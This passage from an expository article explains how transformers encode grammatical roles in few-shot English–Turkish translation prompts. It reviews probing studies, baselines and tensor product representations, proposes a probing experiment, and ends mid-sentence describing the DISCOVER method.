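# How transformers track subject, verb and object when they learn a translation task from examples

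## Grammatical roles, few-shot translation and the inside of a transformer

A large language model is a neural network that computes a probability for every possible next piece of a text. A program can generate text by repeatedly picking a likely piece and adding it to the end. Nearly all current models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of similar layers. Given a few English sentences with their Turkish translations, followed by one more English sentence, a capable model will usually continue with a Turkish translation of the last sentence. Researchers call this few-shot translation.

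English and Turkish order the words in a clause differently, so translating word by word from left to right gives the wrong order. To get the order right, a model needs information about which noun is the subject and which is the object, or at least a stand-in such as position. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside neural networks, try to find where a model stores this information and how it reaches the translated word.

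### Subject, verb and object

Subject, verb and object are grammatical roles that words play in a clause. In "the boy eats one apple", the subject is "the boy", the verb is "eats" and the object is "one apple". In an ordinary English statement, the subject comes before the verb and the object comes after it. The verb agrees with the subject but not with the object, so "eats" becomes "eat" if the subject is "the boys", but doesn't change if the object is "many apples".

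The boy and the apple also have what linguists call thematic roles, which describe their parts in the event. The boy is the agent because he does the eating, and the apple is the patient because it is eaten. A passive sentence changes the grammatical roles but keeps the thematic ones. *Working Group on Core and Oblique Arguments and Adjuncts*, by Universal Dependencies, a project that labels the grammar of many languages under one scheme, pairs the sentence about the boy with "one apple is eaten by the boy". The apple is now the subject, since it comes before the verb and the verb agrees with it. The boy is still the agent, though he now appears in a phrase with "by" that a speaker could leave out.

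The subject of an active sentence is not always an agent either. In "John loves Mary", John is not an agent in the way that George is in "George killed the dragon", because he does nothing to Mary. English grammar still marks John and George the same way. *Simple Verbal Clauses*, also by Universal Dependencies, uses this shared marking to identify subjects and objects. A linguist starts with verbs like "kill", where agent and patient are obvious, notes how the language marks each, and then applies the labels "subject" and "object" to every clause with the same marking, whatever its verb means.

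In "the boy eats one apple", "boy" is the subject, the agent and the first noun, so a measurement of roles inside a model that picks out "boy" could be detecting any of the three. A passive sentence separates the subject from the agent, but the subject still comes first. Separating the subject from the first noun requires a phrase like "the apple that the boy eats", or a language with freer word order.

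### Word order, case and agreement

The linguist Matthew Dryer classified 1,376 languages by the usual order of subject (S), object (O) and verb (V) in clauses where both participants are nouns. Dryer, in *Order of Subject, Object and Verb*, gives these counts:

| Dominant order | Languages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SOV | 564 | Japanese |
| SVO | 488 | English |
| VSO | 95 | Irish |
| VOS | 25 | Nias |
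| OVS | 11 | Hixkaryana |
| OSV | 4 | Nadëb |
| None dominant | 189 | German |

SOV and SVO together cover about three quarters of the sample. Dryer uses "subject" for the more agent-like participant and "object" for the more patient-like one, so the table is strictly about thematic roles, not grammatical ones. The difference seldom matters in plain active clauses.

The counts also group languages with rigid word order together with flexible ones. Russian allows many orders but counts as SVO because that order dominates. In German, the main verb is in the middle of "Der Lehrer trinkt das Wasser" ("the teacher is drinking the water"), but it goes to the end when there is an auxiliary, as in "Der Lehrer hat das Wasser getrunken" ("the teacher has drunk the water"). One translated German sentence in a prompt may therefore show a different order from the one the next sentence uses.

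Word order can be flexible in languages that mark grammatical roles in other ways, such as case endings on nouns or agreement on the verb. In Czech, "chlapec snědl jablko" means "the boy ate an apple", and the boy is still the subject in "jablko snědl chlapec", where the nouns are reversed. "Chlapec" is in the nominative, the case of subjects, and "snědl" is a masculine verb form that agrees with it. A neuter subject such as "jablko" would need "snědlo". The reversal changes only the emphasis, to something like "it was the boy who ate the apple".

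Turkish uses both devices. Dryer's *Order of Object and Verb* illustrates object-before-verb order with "Mehmedi gördüm", "I saw Mehmet". The ending "-i" marks Mehmet as the object, and the final "-m" on the verb marks the subject as "I", so the subject needs no separate word. Because these endings mark the roles, Turkish word order can vary. *Mukayese* (2022), a set of Turkish language-processing benchmarks, lists all six orders of "ben okula gidiyorum" ("I am going to school") as valid, although "okula" is a destination, not an object.

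Written Turkish uses little of this freedom. *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca* (2025), which presents another Turkish benchmark, reports that 3.07% of the clauses in its texts with both an overt subject and an overt object have OSV, OVS, VSO or VOS order. Writers leave out the subject far more often, in 73.64% of finite clauses.

### A translation prompt

*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026), a study of how multilingual models translate between languages with different word orders, includes a set of 154 short clauses in English, Chinese, Russian, Japanese and Turkish. One of them is "the woman closes the window", in Turkish "kadın pencereyi kapatır":

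| Turkish word | Parts | English | Grammatical role |
|---|---|---|---|
| kadın | kadın | the woman | subject |
| pencereyi | pencere + -yi (accusative case) | the window | object |
| kapatır | kapat + -ır (habitual) | closes | verb |

The prompt begins with one or more demonstrations, each a source sentence with its translation, such as "The child opens the door" with "çocuk kapıyı açar". Next comes the query sentence, which is the one to translate, followed by the start of its translation. In *Separating Syntax from Language*, each prompt has a single demonstration from the same set of sentences, and the translation stops just before the word of interest, here after "kadın".

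The next word should be the object, "pencereyi". In the English sentence, "closes" follows "woman", so a model that translated the words in order would produce "kapatır" instead. The result, "kadın kapatır pencereyi", is possible Turkish in the right context, but it differs from the usual word order and from the demonstration. Comparing the probabilities of the two continuations is more informative than marking one as an error.

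The two languages also mark the roles differently. Both English nouns are singular and agree with "closes", so only position shows which one is the subject. The Turkish verb doesn't identify the subject either, since the third person singular usually has no ending of its own. Instead, the "-yi" on "pencereyi" distinguishes the object from the subject. According to the Turkish page of Universal Dependencies' *Features*, this ending goes on definite objects but not indefinite ones: "kitabı okudum" is "I read the book" and "kitap okudum" is "I read a book". To produce "pencereyi", a model therefore has to turn the English noun's position and article into a Turkish suffix.

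In-context learning is doing a task inferred from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the standard form with a list that pairs "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", then ends with "goodbye" unpaired. The model has to infer the relation *f*(*x*) = *y* that the pairs share and apply it to a new *x*. For whole sentences, the relation covers both vocabulary and where the object goes. A model trained on plenty of English and Turkish need not learn either from the prompt, and the examples may only indicate which of its existing abilities to use.

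### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Common English words are often single tokens, while Turkish words, with their strings of suffixes, often take several. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026), which tested whether multilingual models could restore a masked word, excluded words longer than six tokens. Turkish words exceeded that limit so often that the Turkish scores were close to zero and showed little about word order. In the running example, "the next word" therefore means the next token. If a vocabulary splits "pencereyi" into "pencere" and "yi", the model chooses the object noun one step before it produces the case ending.

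The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and every layer then updates the vectors. The vector at position *i* after layer ℓ is the hidden state $h_i^{(\ell)}$. In Llama 3 8B, one of the three models in *Separating Syntax from Language*, there are 32 layers, and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. Leaving out some rescaling steps, one layer computes

$$u_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell-1)} + \sum_{k} A_k^{(\ell)}\big(h_1^{(\ell-1)}, \dots, h_i^{(\ell-1)}\big)$$

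$$h_i^{(\ell)} = u_i^{(\ell)} + F^{(\ell)}\big(u_i^{(\ell)}\big)$$

Each $A_k^{(\ell)}$ is an attention head, a component that copies information from earlier positions to the current one. $F^{(\ell)}$ is the feed-forward layer, a small network that works on one position at a time. Both add their output to the hidden state, making it a running sum that researchers call the residual stream.

A head's output is a weighted average over positions:

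$$A_k(h_1, \dots, h_i) = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, W_k h_j$$

The matrix $W_k$ determines which part of the information at position *j* the head copies. The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are positive and add up to one. The head sets them by computing a "query" vector from $h_i$ (unrelated to the query sentence) and a "key" vector from each $h_j$, then giving more weight to positions whose key matches the query. For example, at the position of "kadın", a head might put most of its weight on the position of "window".

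After the last layer, *L*, the output layer multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix *U* with one row per vocabulary item and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$P(\text{next token} = w) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(U h_i^{(L)}\big)_w$$

Researchers can use a technique called the "logit lens", applying the model's output layer to a hidden state from an earlier layer to see which next word that state already makes most likely.

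The condition *j* ≤ *i* in the sum makes the attention causal, so a position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. In both "the woman closes the window" and "the woman is seen by the child", the woman is the subject, but she is the agent only in the first. If the text before the two sentences is the same, the hidden state at "woman" is identical in both at every layer, because it cannot depend on the verb or the other noun. At most it can encode a prediction, based on the demonstrations and on how English sentences usually go, that this noun will be an agent. The state at "closes" can combine the woman with the verb, and the state at "window" can draw on the whole clause. The full English sentence comes before "kadın", so the state there can draw on all of it.

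Bidirectional models such as BERT, which learn by filling in blanks, do not have this restriction. Every word's hidden state can draw on both sides of the sentence, so a noun's state can reflect a verb that comes after it. Much of what researchers know about syntax in transformers comes from these models. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles, of which 59% studied only bidirectional models and 28% only left-to-right ones. A finding that BERT's state for the first noun encodes the noun's role does not directly apply to a left-to-right model that has not yet read the verb.

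### From the source sentence to the next word

Producing "pencereyi" after "kadın" involves several problems, and researchers have mostly studied them one at a time.

The hidden states have to link each noun to its role. It is not enough for them to contain "woman", "window", "subject" and "object", because "the woman closes the window" and "the window closes the woman" would both supply those four items.

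The model then has to move that information to where it is needed. Subject–verb agreement is the classic small-scale case, and Lampinen and colleagues count it as a minimal form of in-context learning. In "boys who Fred chases feed cats", the information that "boys" is plural has to reach the position just before "feed", past a singular noun and another verb. In the translation prompt, the information has to move further and from one language into another.

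The demonstrations also have to affect the output. The same English sentence could come before a French translation, where the verb would follow the subject. Only the earlier part of the prompt, with the language label and the first Turkish word, shows that the translation is in Turkish and that the object comes next.

At "kadın", the model also has to locate the next word to translate in the English sentence. It could use a head that attends to the object, or one that copies the last word of the query sentence. Both would give "window", so a correct translation of a three-part clause cannot show which happened. A longer sentence such as "the woman closes the window in the morning" would help distinguish them, and so would a passive one.

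Finally, the model has to choose a token, and it may choose the grammatical role (object over verb) separately from the language (Turkish over English). *Separating Syntax from Language* tests this with activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another and measures how the output changes.

Most of what researchers know about how transformers represent grammatical roles comes from single English sentences, with no demonstrations or translation task. Of the articles that Graichen and colleagues reviewed, 69% dealt with English alone. Only 19% used methods that intervene on a model, while the rest observed it. Observation can show that a hidden state contains a role, but not that the model uses it. The review left out encoder–decoder models, which many dedicated translation systems use.

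## Reading subject, verb and object from hidden states with trained classifiers

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of a text from a model's hidden states, while the model stays fixed. If a probe can identify the subject in sentences it wasn't trained on, the hidden states must contain information that distinguishes the subject from the other words. This information may be the subject's grammatical role, but it may also be the word itself or its position in the sentence.

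### How a linear probe works

The simplest kind is the linear probe. It takes the hidden state at token *i* after layer ℓ and computes a probability for each possible answer *k*:

$$P(y = k) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(A\,h_i^{(\ell)} + b\big)_k$$

Training adjusts only the matrix *A* and the vector *b*, so each answer's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state.

Researchers train such probes on two kinds of task. In the first, the probe takes the state of one noun and predicts whether that noun is a subject or an object. In the second, it takes a state that comes after the whole sentence, such as the one at the final period, and predicts which word was the subject, with as many possible answers as there are nouns in the data. The second task is closer to what translation requires, because after "kadın" the model has to find the object "window" from a position outside the English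 sentence.

To train a probe, a researcher chooses a token position and a layer, runs the model on labeled sentences and saves the hidden state there. The researcher trains the probe on most of the saved states and measures its accuracy on the rest. Repeating this for every layer shows how accuracy changes with depth.

A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline. One common baseline is a model with the same architecture but random weights. Its hidden states still depend on the input words and their order, so a probe can sometimes do well on them. Only the improvement over that score reflects what the trained model learned.

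Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced another baseline, the control task, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* to measure how much a probe can memorize. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained a probe to predict it. Linguistic knowledge can't help with random labels, so the probe can succeed only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On the first layer of ELMo, a language model older than the transformers in this field, a linear probe for parts of speech scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points.

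The choice of measure can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's second layer gave slightly lower accuracy (96.6%) than the first but higher selectivity (31.4), possibly because word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks of this kind don't resemble language. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best possible solution is to memorize each word's label. The objection is stronger for roles, since almost any noun can be a subject in one sentence and an object in another. Researchers studying roles can therefore make every noun appear equally often as subject and object. A probe that only memorizes words will then do no better than chance (50%) at telling the two roles apart.

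A harder comparison uses a model trained on text with scrambled word order. *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021) found it unclear whether trained probes could meaningfully distinguish such models from normal ones. Comparing the probabilities the models gave to grammatical and ungrammatical words revealed some failures that the probes had missed. Doubts like these may have discouraged researchers from using probes. Graichen and colleagues counted 27 studies from 2022 that probed bidirectional models for syntax, and 11 from 2023.

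### Word identity and position

In most sentences, the roles are easy to guess from the words alone. Given "chopped", "chef" and "onion", a reader would guess that the chef did the chopping. In *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) therefore looked separately at nouns whose roles are hard to guess. They trained probes with 64 hidden units on BERT and GPT-2 hidden states for 864 subjects and 864 objects from ordinary English sentences. They also trained a probe on the fixed word vectors that enter the model, and called a noun typical if that probe leaned toward its correct role.

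The probes were accurate at every layer for typical nouns, but only after the middle layers for atypical ones, such as inanimate subjects. Because most nouns are typical, the average over all nouns was high at every layer, which on its own would wrongly suggest that BERT works out subjects and objects almost immediately.

In the higher layers, the same probes accurately classified both the original sentences and versions with the two nouns swapped, like "The onion chopped the chef". Both versions contain the same words, so the correct classifications must have depended on word order.

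The researchers tested whether a noun's rough position in the sentence was enough by training and testing new probes on sentences in which no word had moved more than two places. Accuracy on atypical nouns fell to about chance, so rough position is not enough. However, a shift of two places can put a subject after its verb, so the original probes may have detected the noun just before the verb, which is the subject in a plain English clause.

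Results for GPT-2 were similar to those for BERT, although GPT-2 processes text only from left to right. At "onion" in the swapped sentence, the only earlier word available to GPT-2 is "The". A probe at that position can at best detect that no verb has appeared yet, which makes the noun a likely subject.

Testing probes across languages only partly addresses this problem. In *Deep Subjecthood*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and colleagues (2021) trained similar probes on multilingual BERT in 24 languages and tested each one on the others. In most languages, accuracy within the language passed 90% between layers 7 and 10. Accuracy across language pairs averaged 82.61% at layer 10, so the model represents subjects and objects in partly the same way across languages. However, of the 1,187 languages in Dryer's sample that have a dominant order, 1,147 put the subject before the object, so a probe that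 had learned "the earlier noun" in English would also do well in Turkish or Japanese. The researchers also left passive subjects out of the training data, because including them would have mixed up grammatical subjects with agents.

### Probes for all three roles on 29,645 sentences

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, trained separate probes for subject, verb and object. Every sentence has the form "the X will verb the Y", as in "the carpenter will see the magician". The nouns are 77 occupations and the verbs are "see", "help", "visit", "teach" and "call". Using every combination gives 77 × 77 × 5 = 29,645 sentences, and they trained the probes on 23,717 of them. The sentences came without demonstrations or a translation task.

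The main results come from three embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, usually for search. Each probe took that vector and named the subject or object out of 77 nouns, or the verb out of five:

| Model | Subject | Verb | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 99.26% | 100.00% | 96.49% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 99.83% | 100.00% | 99.87% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 99.93% | 100.00% | 99.87% |

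(The paper's table lists the last model as Qwen3-8B, but its description matches the embedding version.) Zhang and McCoy also report high accuracy for three ordinary left-to-right language models, this time from the last layer's hidden state at the final period.

Random guessing would give 1.3% for the nouns and 20% for the verb. A more useful baseline is a probe reading a vector that contains the sentence's words but not their order. That probe could narrow the subject down to two nouns but would have to guess between them, so it would be right about half the time. The noun scores are far above that, so the vectors must also encode which noun is the subject and which is the object.

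The hidden states may encode grammatical role only as a position. The subject and the agent are both always the second word, and the object is always the last, so a probe that finds the second word would do just as well as one that finds the subject. Zhang and McCoy report no scores from an untrained model or a control task, either of which would show how much of the accuracy comes from word identity and position being preserved through the network.

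The perfect verb scores are even weaker evidence about roles. The five verbs appear only as verbs, so a classifier could identify the verb from the words alone, without their order.

The test sentences were new combinations of words the probes had seen in training. Each noun is the subject of 385 sentences and the object of 385, and a random split puts about 300 of each in the training data, so the probes never had to recognize a noun in a new role. Zhang and McCoy chose a fixed template to study how a vector could join a word to its role as a tensor product, and the fixed structure helps with that.

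### Questions about roles in small models

Natural sentences avoid the fixed template but bring back the clues in the words. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, trained four small left-to-right transformers from scratch on Wikipedia text and then tested them with questions about thematic roles. For "The dog took a long walk in the park", the question "Who took a walk?" has the answer "the dog". The input consists of the question, a separator token and the sentence. Two linear readouts give every token a score as the start and as the end of the answer:

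$$s_i = w_{\text{start}} \cdot h_i \qquad e_i = w_{\text{end}} \cdot h_i$$

The measure is F1, which combines the share of predicted words that are correct with the share of correct words that the model predicted.

They compared three conditions. In the first, the transformer layers keep their random starting weights. In the second, the layers have been through pre-training on Wikipedia and then stay frozen while the readouts train. In the third, fine-tuning updates the whole model. The last two columns of the table come from a stricter version of the first two conditions:

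| Transformer parameters | Random | Frozen | Fine-tuned | Random, strict | Frozen, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 | 24.4 | 23.9 |
| 3.2 million | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 | 27.4 | 27.9 |
| 18.9 million | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 | 27.8 | 30.5 |
| 56.7 million | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 | 28.0 | 31.6 |

In the largest model, the frozen layers score 18.6 points higher than random ones, which is 47% of the gain from full fine-tuning. On its own, this result would suggest that a model learns much of what it needs to answer such questions just by predicting text.

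Although the rest of each model was frozen, the token embeddings, the vectors that represent each word on its way into the first layer, kept training along with the readouts. Griffiths and Musolesi allowed this because the models' earlier training had never used the separator token as a separator, and they would otherwise have had trouble parsing the input. In the largest model, this adds about 23 million trainable numbers to the 1,536 in the two readouts. Changing a word's embedding changes what every later layer receives, so training could adjust the inputs until the frozen layers happened to produce useful states.

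The embedding for "dog" is the same in "the dog bit the child" as in "the child bit the dog", so the layers still have to compute who bit whom. The random condition also had trainable embeddings, so comparing against it helps control for the effect of training them. It may not remove that effect entirely, since pre-trained layers could respond better to the adjusted embeddings than random layers do.

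The strict version held every embedding fixed except the separator's. The gain in the largest model then shrank from 18.6 points to 3.6. The gain was still statistically significant in the two larger models, but not in the two smaller ones.

Griffiths and Musolesi also trained a separate linear probe on each layer of the original models, which had not been trained on the questions. With only 500 training examples, F1 ranged from 10% to 26% across layers and model sizes. In related probes of checkpoints saved during pre-training, the best layer of the largest model reached 30.8%. The embeddings alone scored about 10 points lower than the transformer layers, so the layers do add something. These scores are not comparable with the 44.7% in the table, because the probes were trained on different amounts of data.

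Even the strict gain does not isolate the roles of subject and object. More than half of the answers were themes, the category that includes patients, and only about a fifth were agents. Times and places made up much of the rest. A question starting with "who" also signals that the answer is a person, whatever that person's role. None of the tests required the models to distinguish a sentence from the same sentence with its subject and object swapped.

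In the same study, Griffiths and Musolesi also tested whether the models depend on the neurons that seem to encode roles. They set the weights of agent-selective neurons to zero before fine-tuning, then measured F1 on questions about agents. The score fell by 2.9 points in the smallest model but rose by 14.4 in the largest. Those are single runs, but repeated tests on existing models that removed the neurons after training the readout also showed a smaller drop in the larger model, with 9.4 points lost in GPT-2 Small and 0.8 in GPT-2 Medium. Models therefore do not always need the neurons that seem to encode a role.

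### When similar sentences mean opposite things

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, set out to remove the clues that natural sentences offer. They wrote 94 base sentences in which either participant could plausibly be the agent, each with four variants. For "the lawyer saved the author", these were:

| Variant | Who does the saving | Structure |
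|---|---|---|
| the attorney rescued the writer | same | active |
| the author was saved by the lawyer | same | passive |
| the author saved the lawyer | reversed | active |
| the attorney was rescued by the writer | reversed | passive |

They fed the sentences to BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B, took one hidden state per sentence, and computed the cosine similarity between the hidden states of the base sentence and each variant. They took the hidden state from a special token that stands for the whole sentence in BERT, and from the final period in the other models.

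In all four models, "the author saved the lawyer" was closer to the base sentence than "the author was saved by the lawyer". The models' states were more similar when two sentences shared a structure than when they described the same event. When 117 people rated the same kinds of sentence pairs, they instead judged the passive sentence, which describes the same event as the base sentence, to be more similar.

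Roles could still occupy a small part of the hidden state, so a second experiment looked for them with classifiers. Its 1,200 sentences described someone giving something to someone, in 12 structures ranging from "the man gave the woman the milk" to passives that begin with the milk and end with the man. A linear classifier received the difference between two sentences' hidden states and predicted whether the agent and recipient were the same in both or reversed. It was trained on ten structures and tested on the other two, and this was repeated for all 66 possible pairs of test structures.

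Accuracy was mostly below 0.6, with chance at 0.5. It was somewhat higher on average at the best layer, the fifth in GPT-2, but ranged there from 0.32 to 0.995 depending on which structures were left out of training. A score of 0.32, well below chance, suggests that the classifier had learned a rule that gave the wrong answer in the new structures, such as one based on noun order.

Denning and colleagues got better results when they gave a classifier the attention weights between the main words of the two sentences, separately for each head in BERT. The best of the 144 heads scored 0.79, and several others also scored well. The best head did about equally well however much the structures differed. In most structures, its verb-to-agent weight was higher than its verb-to-patient weight (the patient here is the recipient), wherever the two nouns appeared. They didn't test heads in the other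 models, because a verb in those models cannot attend to nouns that come after it. The result therefore doesn't show that a left-to-right model has such a head when it translates.

### Why the results differ

Zhang and McCoy could read the subject and object from hidden states almost perfectly, while Denning and colleagues found little sign of agents and patients in them. The choice of token explains little of this difference. Both groups used the final period for left-to-right models, and Denning and colleagues' similarity results changed little when they averaged over all tokens or used the verb's token in BERT. But neither group read the hidden states of the nouns, where role information might be easier to find.

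The similarity results don't conflict with successful probes. Suppose a hidden state of length 1 contains one number that is +0.1 or −0.1 depending on which noun is the agent, and another that is +0.3 or −0.3 depending on whether the sentence is active or passive. Swapping the nouns flips the sign of the first number, which gives a cosine similarity of 1 − 2(0.1)² = 0.98 with the original. Making the sentence passive flips the sign of the second, which gives 1 − 2(0.3)² = 0.82. The swapped sentence is more similar to the original, as Denning and colleagues found, yet a linear probe could read the agent without error. Low influence on similarity shows that roles take up a small share of the state, but that can be enough for a model to use.

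The classifier results in the second experiment are harder to reconcile with the near-perfect probes. The discrepancy most likely comes from the sentences used. Zhang and McCoy's sentences are all active, and the same word is always the subject, the agent and the first noun. Across Denning and colleagues' 12 structures, neither position nor grammatical role is enough to identify the agent. A state that recorded only the order of the nouns would therefore produce high scores in Zhang and McCoy's study and poor ones in Denning and colleagues'.

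The classifiers' task may also explain part of the gap. Suppose a number in the hidden state is +1 when the man is the agent and −1 when the woman is. Subtracting one sentence's state from another's gives 0 when the agents match, and +2 or −2 when they differ, depending on which sentence comes first. No single linear cutoff separates 0 from both. The classifier still scored 0.995 in one test, so this did not always prevent it from succeeding, but it makes the low average weaker evidence than a direct probe's failure to identify the agent would be.

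In its review of earlier work on probes, *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a failed linear probe shows only that a property isn't linearly decodable at the chosen point. A direct probe for the agent, trained on some of the 12 structures and tested on the others, would settle more of the disagreement than another similarity measurement. Running the probe on the same models would also help, since the two studies had none in common.

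### Probing roles inside a translation prompt

All of these results come from sentences outside a translation prompt. No published study seems to train probes for subject, verb and object at each layer inside few-shot translation prompts, although one could exist under another description. *Separating Syntax from Language* has suitable clauses and real translation prompts, but uses the logit lens and activation patching instead of trained probes. *Pruning Multilingual Large Language Models for Multilingual Inference* (2024) examined hidden states from few-shot translation demonstrations, but did so to prune the models. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) studied models that were learning a language from examples in the prompt, and trained probes to detect short word sequences and whether two positions shared the same underlying state, but not grammatical roles.

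A study that filled the gap would need source sentences in which the subject, the agent and the first noun vary independently. Four English structures are enough:

| Source sentence | First noun | Subject | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| the woman sees the child | woman | woman | woman |
| the woman is seen by the child | woman | woman | child |
| it is the child that the woman sees | child | woman | woman |
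| it is by the child that the woman is seen | child | woman | child |

Swapping "woman" and "child" gives four more sentences. Across all eight, neither the first noun nor the agent predicts the subject. With 20 nouns and five verbs, the design yields 20 × 19 × 5 × 4 = 7,600 sentences, and each noun appears equally often in each role.

Training a probe only on the first structure and testing it on the others would show whether it had learned to identify the first noun, the subject or the agent. On "it is the child that the woman sees", it would output "child" if it had learned the first noun, and "woman" if it had learned the subject or the agent. Passive sentences would then distinguish the last two, because their subject is not the agent.

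One confound remains in English because the subject is the last noun before the verb in all four structures. Turkish sources can remove it because either noun can come right before the verb. The object does in "kadın çocuğu görür" ("the woman sees the child"), and the subject does in the reordered "çocuğu kadın görür". Turkish also marks the object with an ending, which a probe trained on Turkish could detect. A probe trained on English sources and tested on Turkish ones would have no such ending to learn from.

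Testing for the verb requires different sentences, because a probe can classify "sees" as a verb from the word alone. "The woman that calls the child sees the teacher" has two verbs, so the probe has to pick out the main one. Including a second version with "calls" and "sees" exchanged makes each word the main verb equally often.

The two most important positions in the prompt are the end of the query sentence, where the model has processed the whole clause but has not started to translate it, and "kadın", where it has to predict the next Turkish word. Probing at "kadın" raises a problem that single sentences don't have. The next word in Turkish is the object, and the hidden state likely already contains it, so a probe could identify the object just by detecting the upcoming word. Prompts that translate the same sentences into French would test for this, because in French the verb comes next.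 If the probe can still identify the object there, the information isn't just a prediction of the next word.

The demonstrations should use nouns that don't appear in the query, and each set of demonstrations should come before all eight versions of a sentence, so that the set can't reveal the answer. Repeating the measurements without demonstrations would show whether demonstrations change how well a probe can read the roles, or only how the model uses those roles. The test set should include nouns that appear in the probe's training data as subjects but never as objects, and vice versa.

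For baselines, the study could use an untrained copy of the model, a control task, and the best classifier that works from surface features such as word order and the presence of "by". *Excess Separability* requires a similar surface classifier in its own setting. The study should also report accuracy separately for queries that the model translates correctly and those in which it confuses the two nouns. If the probe identifies the right object even when the translation has the wrong one, the model has the information but fails to use it. The study could then use activation patching to look for where the information gets lost.

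## How a word is joined to its role

A probe can show that a hidden state contains the subject of a sentence, but not how the state stores it. The simplest way to combine words is to add up their vectors. If *e*(*w*) is the vector for the word *w*, then

$$e(\text{cats}) + e(\text{chase}) + e(\text{dogs}) = e(\text{dogs}) + e(\text{chase}) + e(\text{cats})$$

so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same representation. Adding vectors for "subject" and "object" would change both sums by the same amount. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem: a network has to represent which items belong together, as well as which items are present.

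### Multiplying words by roles

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed the tensor product representation as a solution. It treats a sentence as a set of fillers (the words) in roles (the positions they occupy). Each filler has a vector *f* and each role has a vector *r*. Multiplying every number in *f* by every number in *r* gives a matrix, the tensor product *f* ⊗ *r*. The sum of these matrices represents the sentence.

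Two dimensions are enough for a small example. Let cats = (1, 0), dogs = (0, 1), subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1), and leave out the verb, which is the same in both sentences. For "cats chase dogs", the sum is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and for "dogs chase cats" it is

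$$\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The two sentences have different matrices, although their noun vectors add up to (1, 1) in both cases. Multiplying a sentence's matrix by the subject vector gives the first column of the matrix, which is (1, 0), or cats, for the first sentence and (0, 1), or dogs, for the second. This step, called unbinding, recovers the filler from its role.

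A role vector can unbind its own filler here because the two roles are perpendicular and have length 1. In general, unbinding role *j* takes a vector $u_j$ whose product with $r_j$ is 1 and whose product with every other role vector is 0:

$$\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big)u_j = \sum_i f_i\,(r_i \cdot u_j) = f_j$$

If the object vector were (1, 1) instead, the unbinding vector for the subject would be (1, −1). Unbinding vectors exist as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

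A hidden state is a list of numbers, not a matrix, and there is no reason for its numbers to line up neatly with words and roles. Researchers who look for this structure in real networks therefore use a more flexible formula:

$$h = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

*W* flattens the matrix into a list, then stretches, rotates and resizes it to fit the hidden state. The vector *b* is the same for every sentence.

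Zhang and McCoy used this formula to build linear probes without training them on labeled hidden states. Each probe approximately reverses *W*, unbinds a role and compares the result with each possible word's vector. On their subject–verb–object sentences, these probes were about as accurate as trained ones. The subject and object probes use the same noun vectors and differ only in the role they unbind.

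The formula also predicts additive analogies between sentences. Changing the subject from "actor" to "chef" should change the hidden state by

$$W\big((f_{\text{chef}} - f_{\text{actor}}) \otimes r_{\text{subject}}\big)$$

whatever the verb and object are, because everything else cancels. So starting from "the actor will see the student", subtracting "the actor will help the magician" and adding "the chef will help the magician" should land close to "the chef will see the student". In the embedding model ModernBERT, Zhang and McCoy found that such differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 across analogous pairs of sentences. The differences predicted by the fitted formula matched the real ones at 0.94.

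However, the analogies would also hold if a model used unrelated vectors for "actor as subject" and "chef as subject", since the rest of the sentence would still cancel out. They are evidence that the model represents a sentence as a sum of parts, but not that each part is a word multiplied by a role.

### Fitting the formula to a network

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) apply a method called DISCOVER to test whether networks use this kind of structure. They run a network on many inputs and save its hidden states. They then choose a role scheme, a rule that lists the fillers and roles in each input, and train the filler vectors, the role vectors, *W* and *b* so that the formula reproduces the saved states as closely as possible. Finally, they replace the network's states with the formula's output and let the rest of the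 network run. The score is the share of new inputs for which the network's whole output is still correct.

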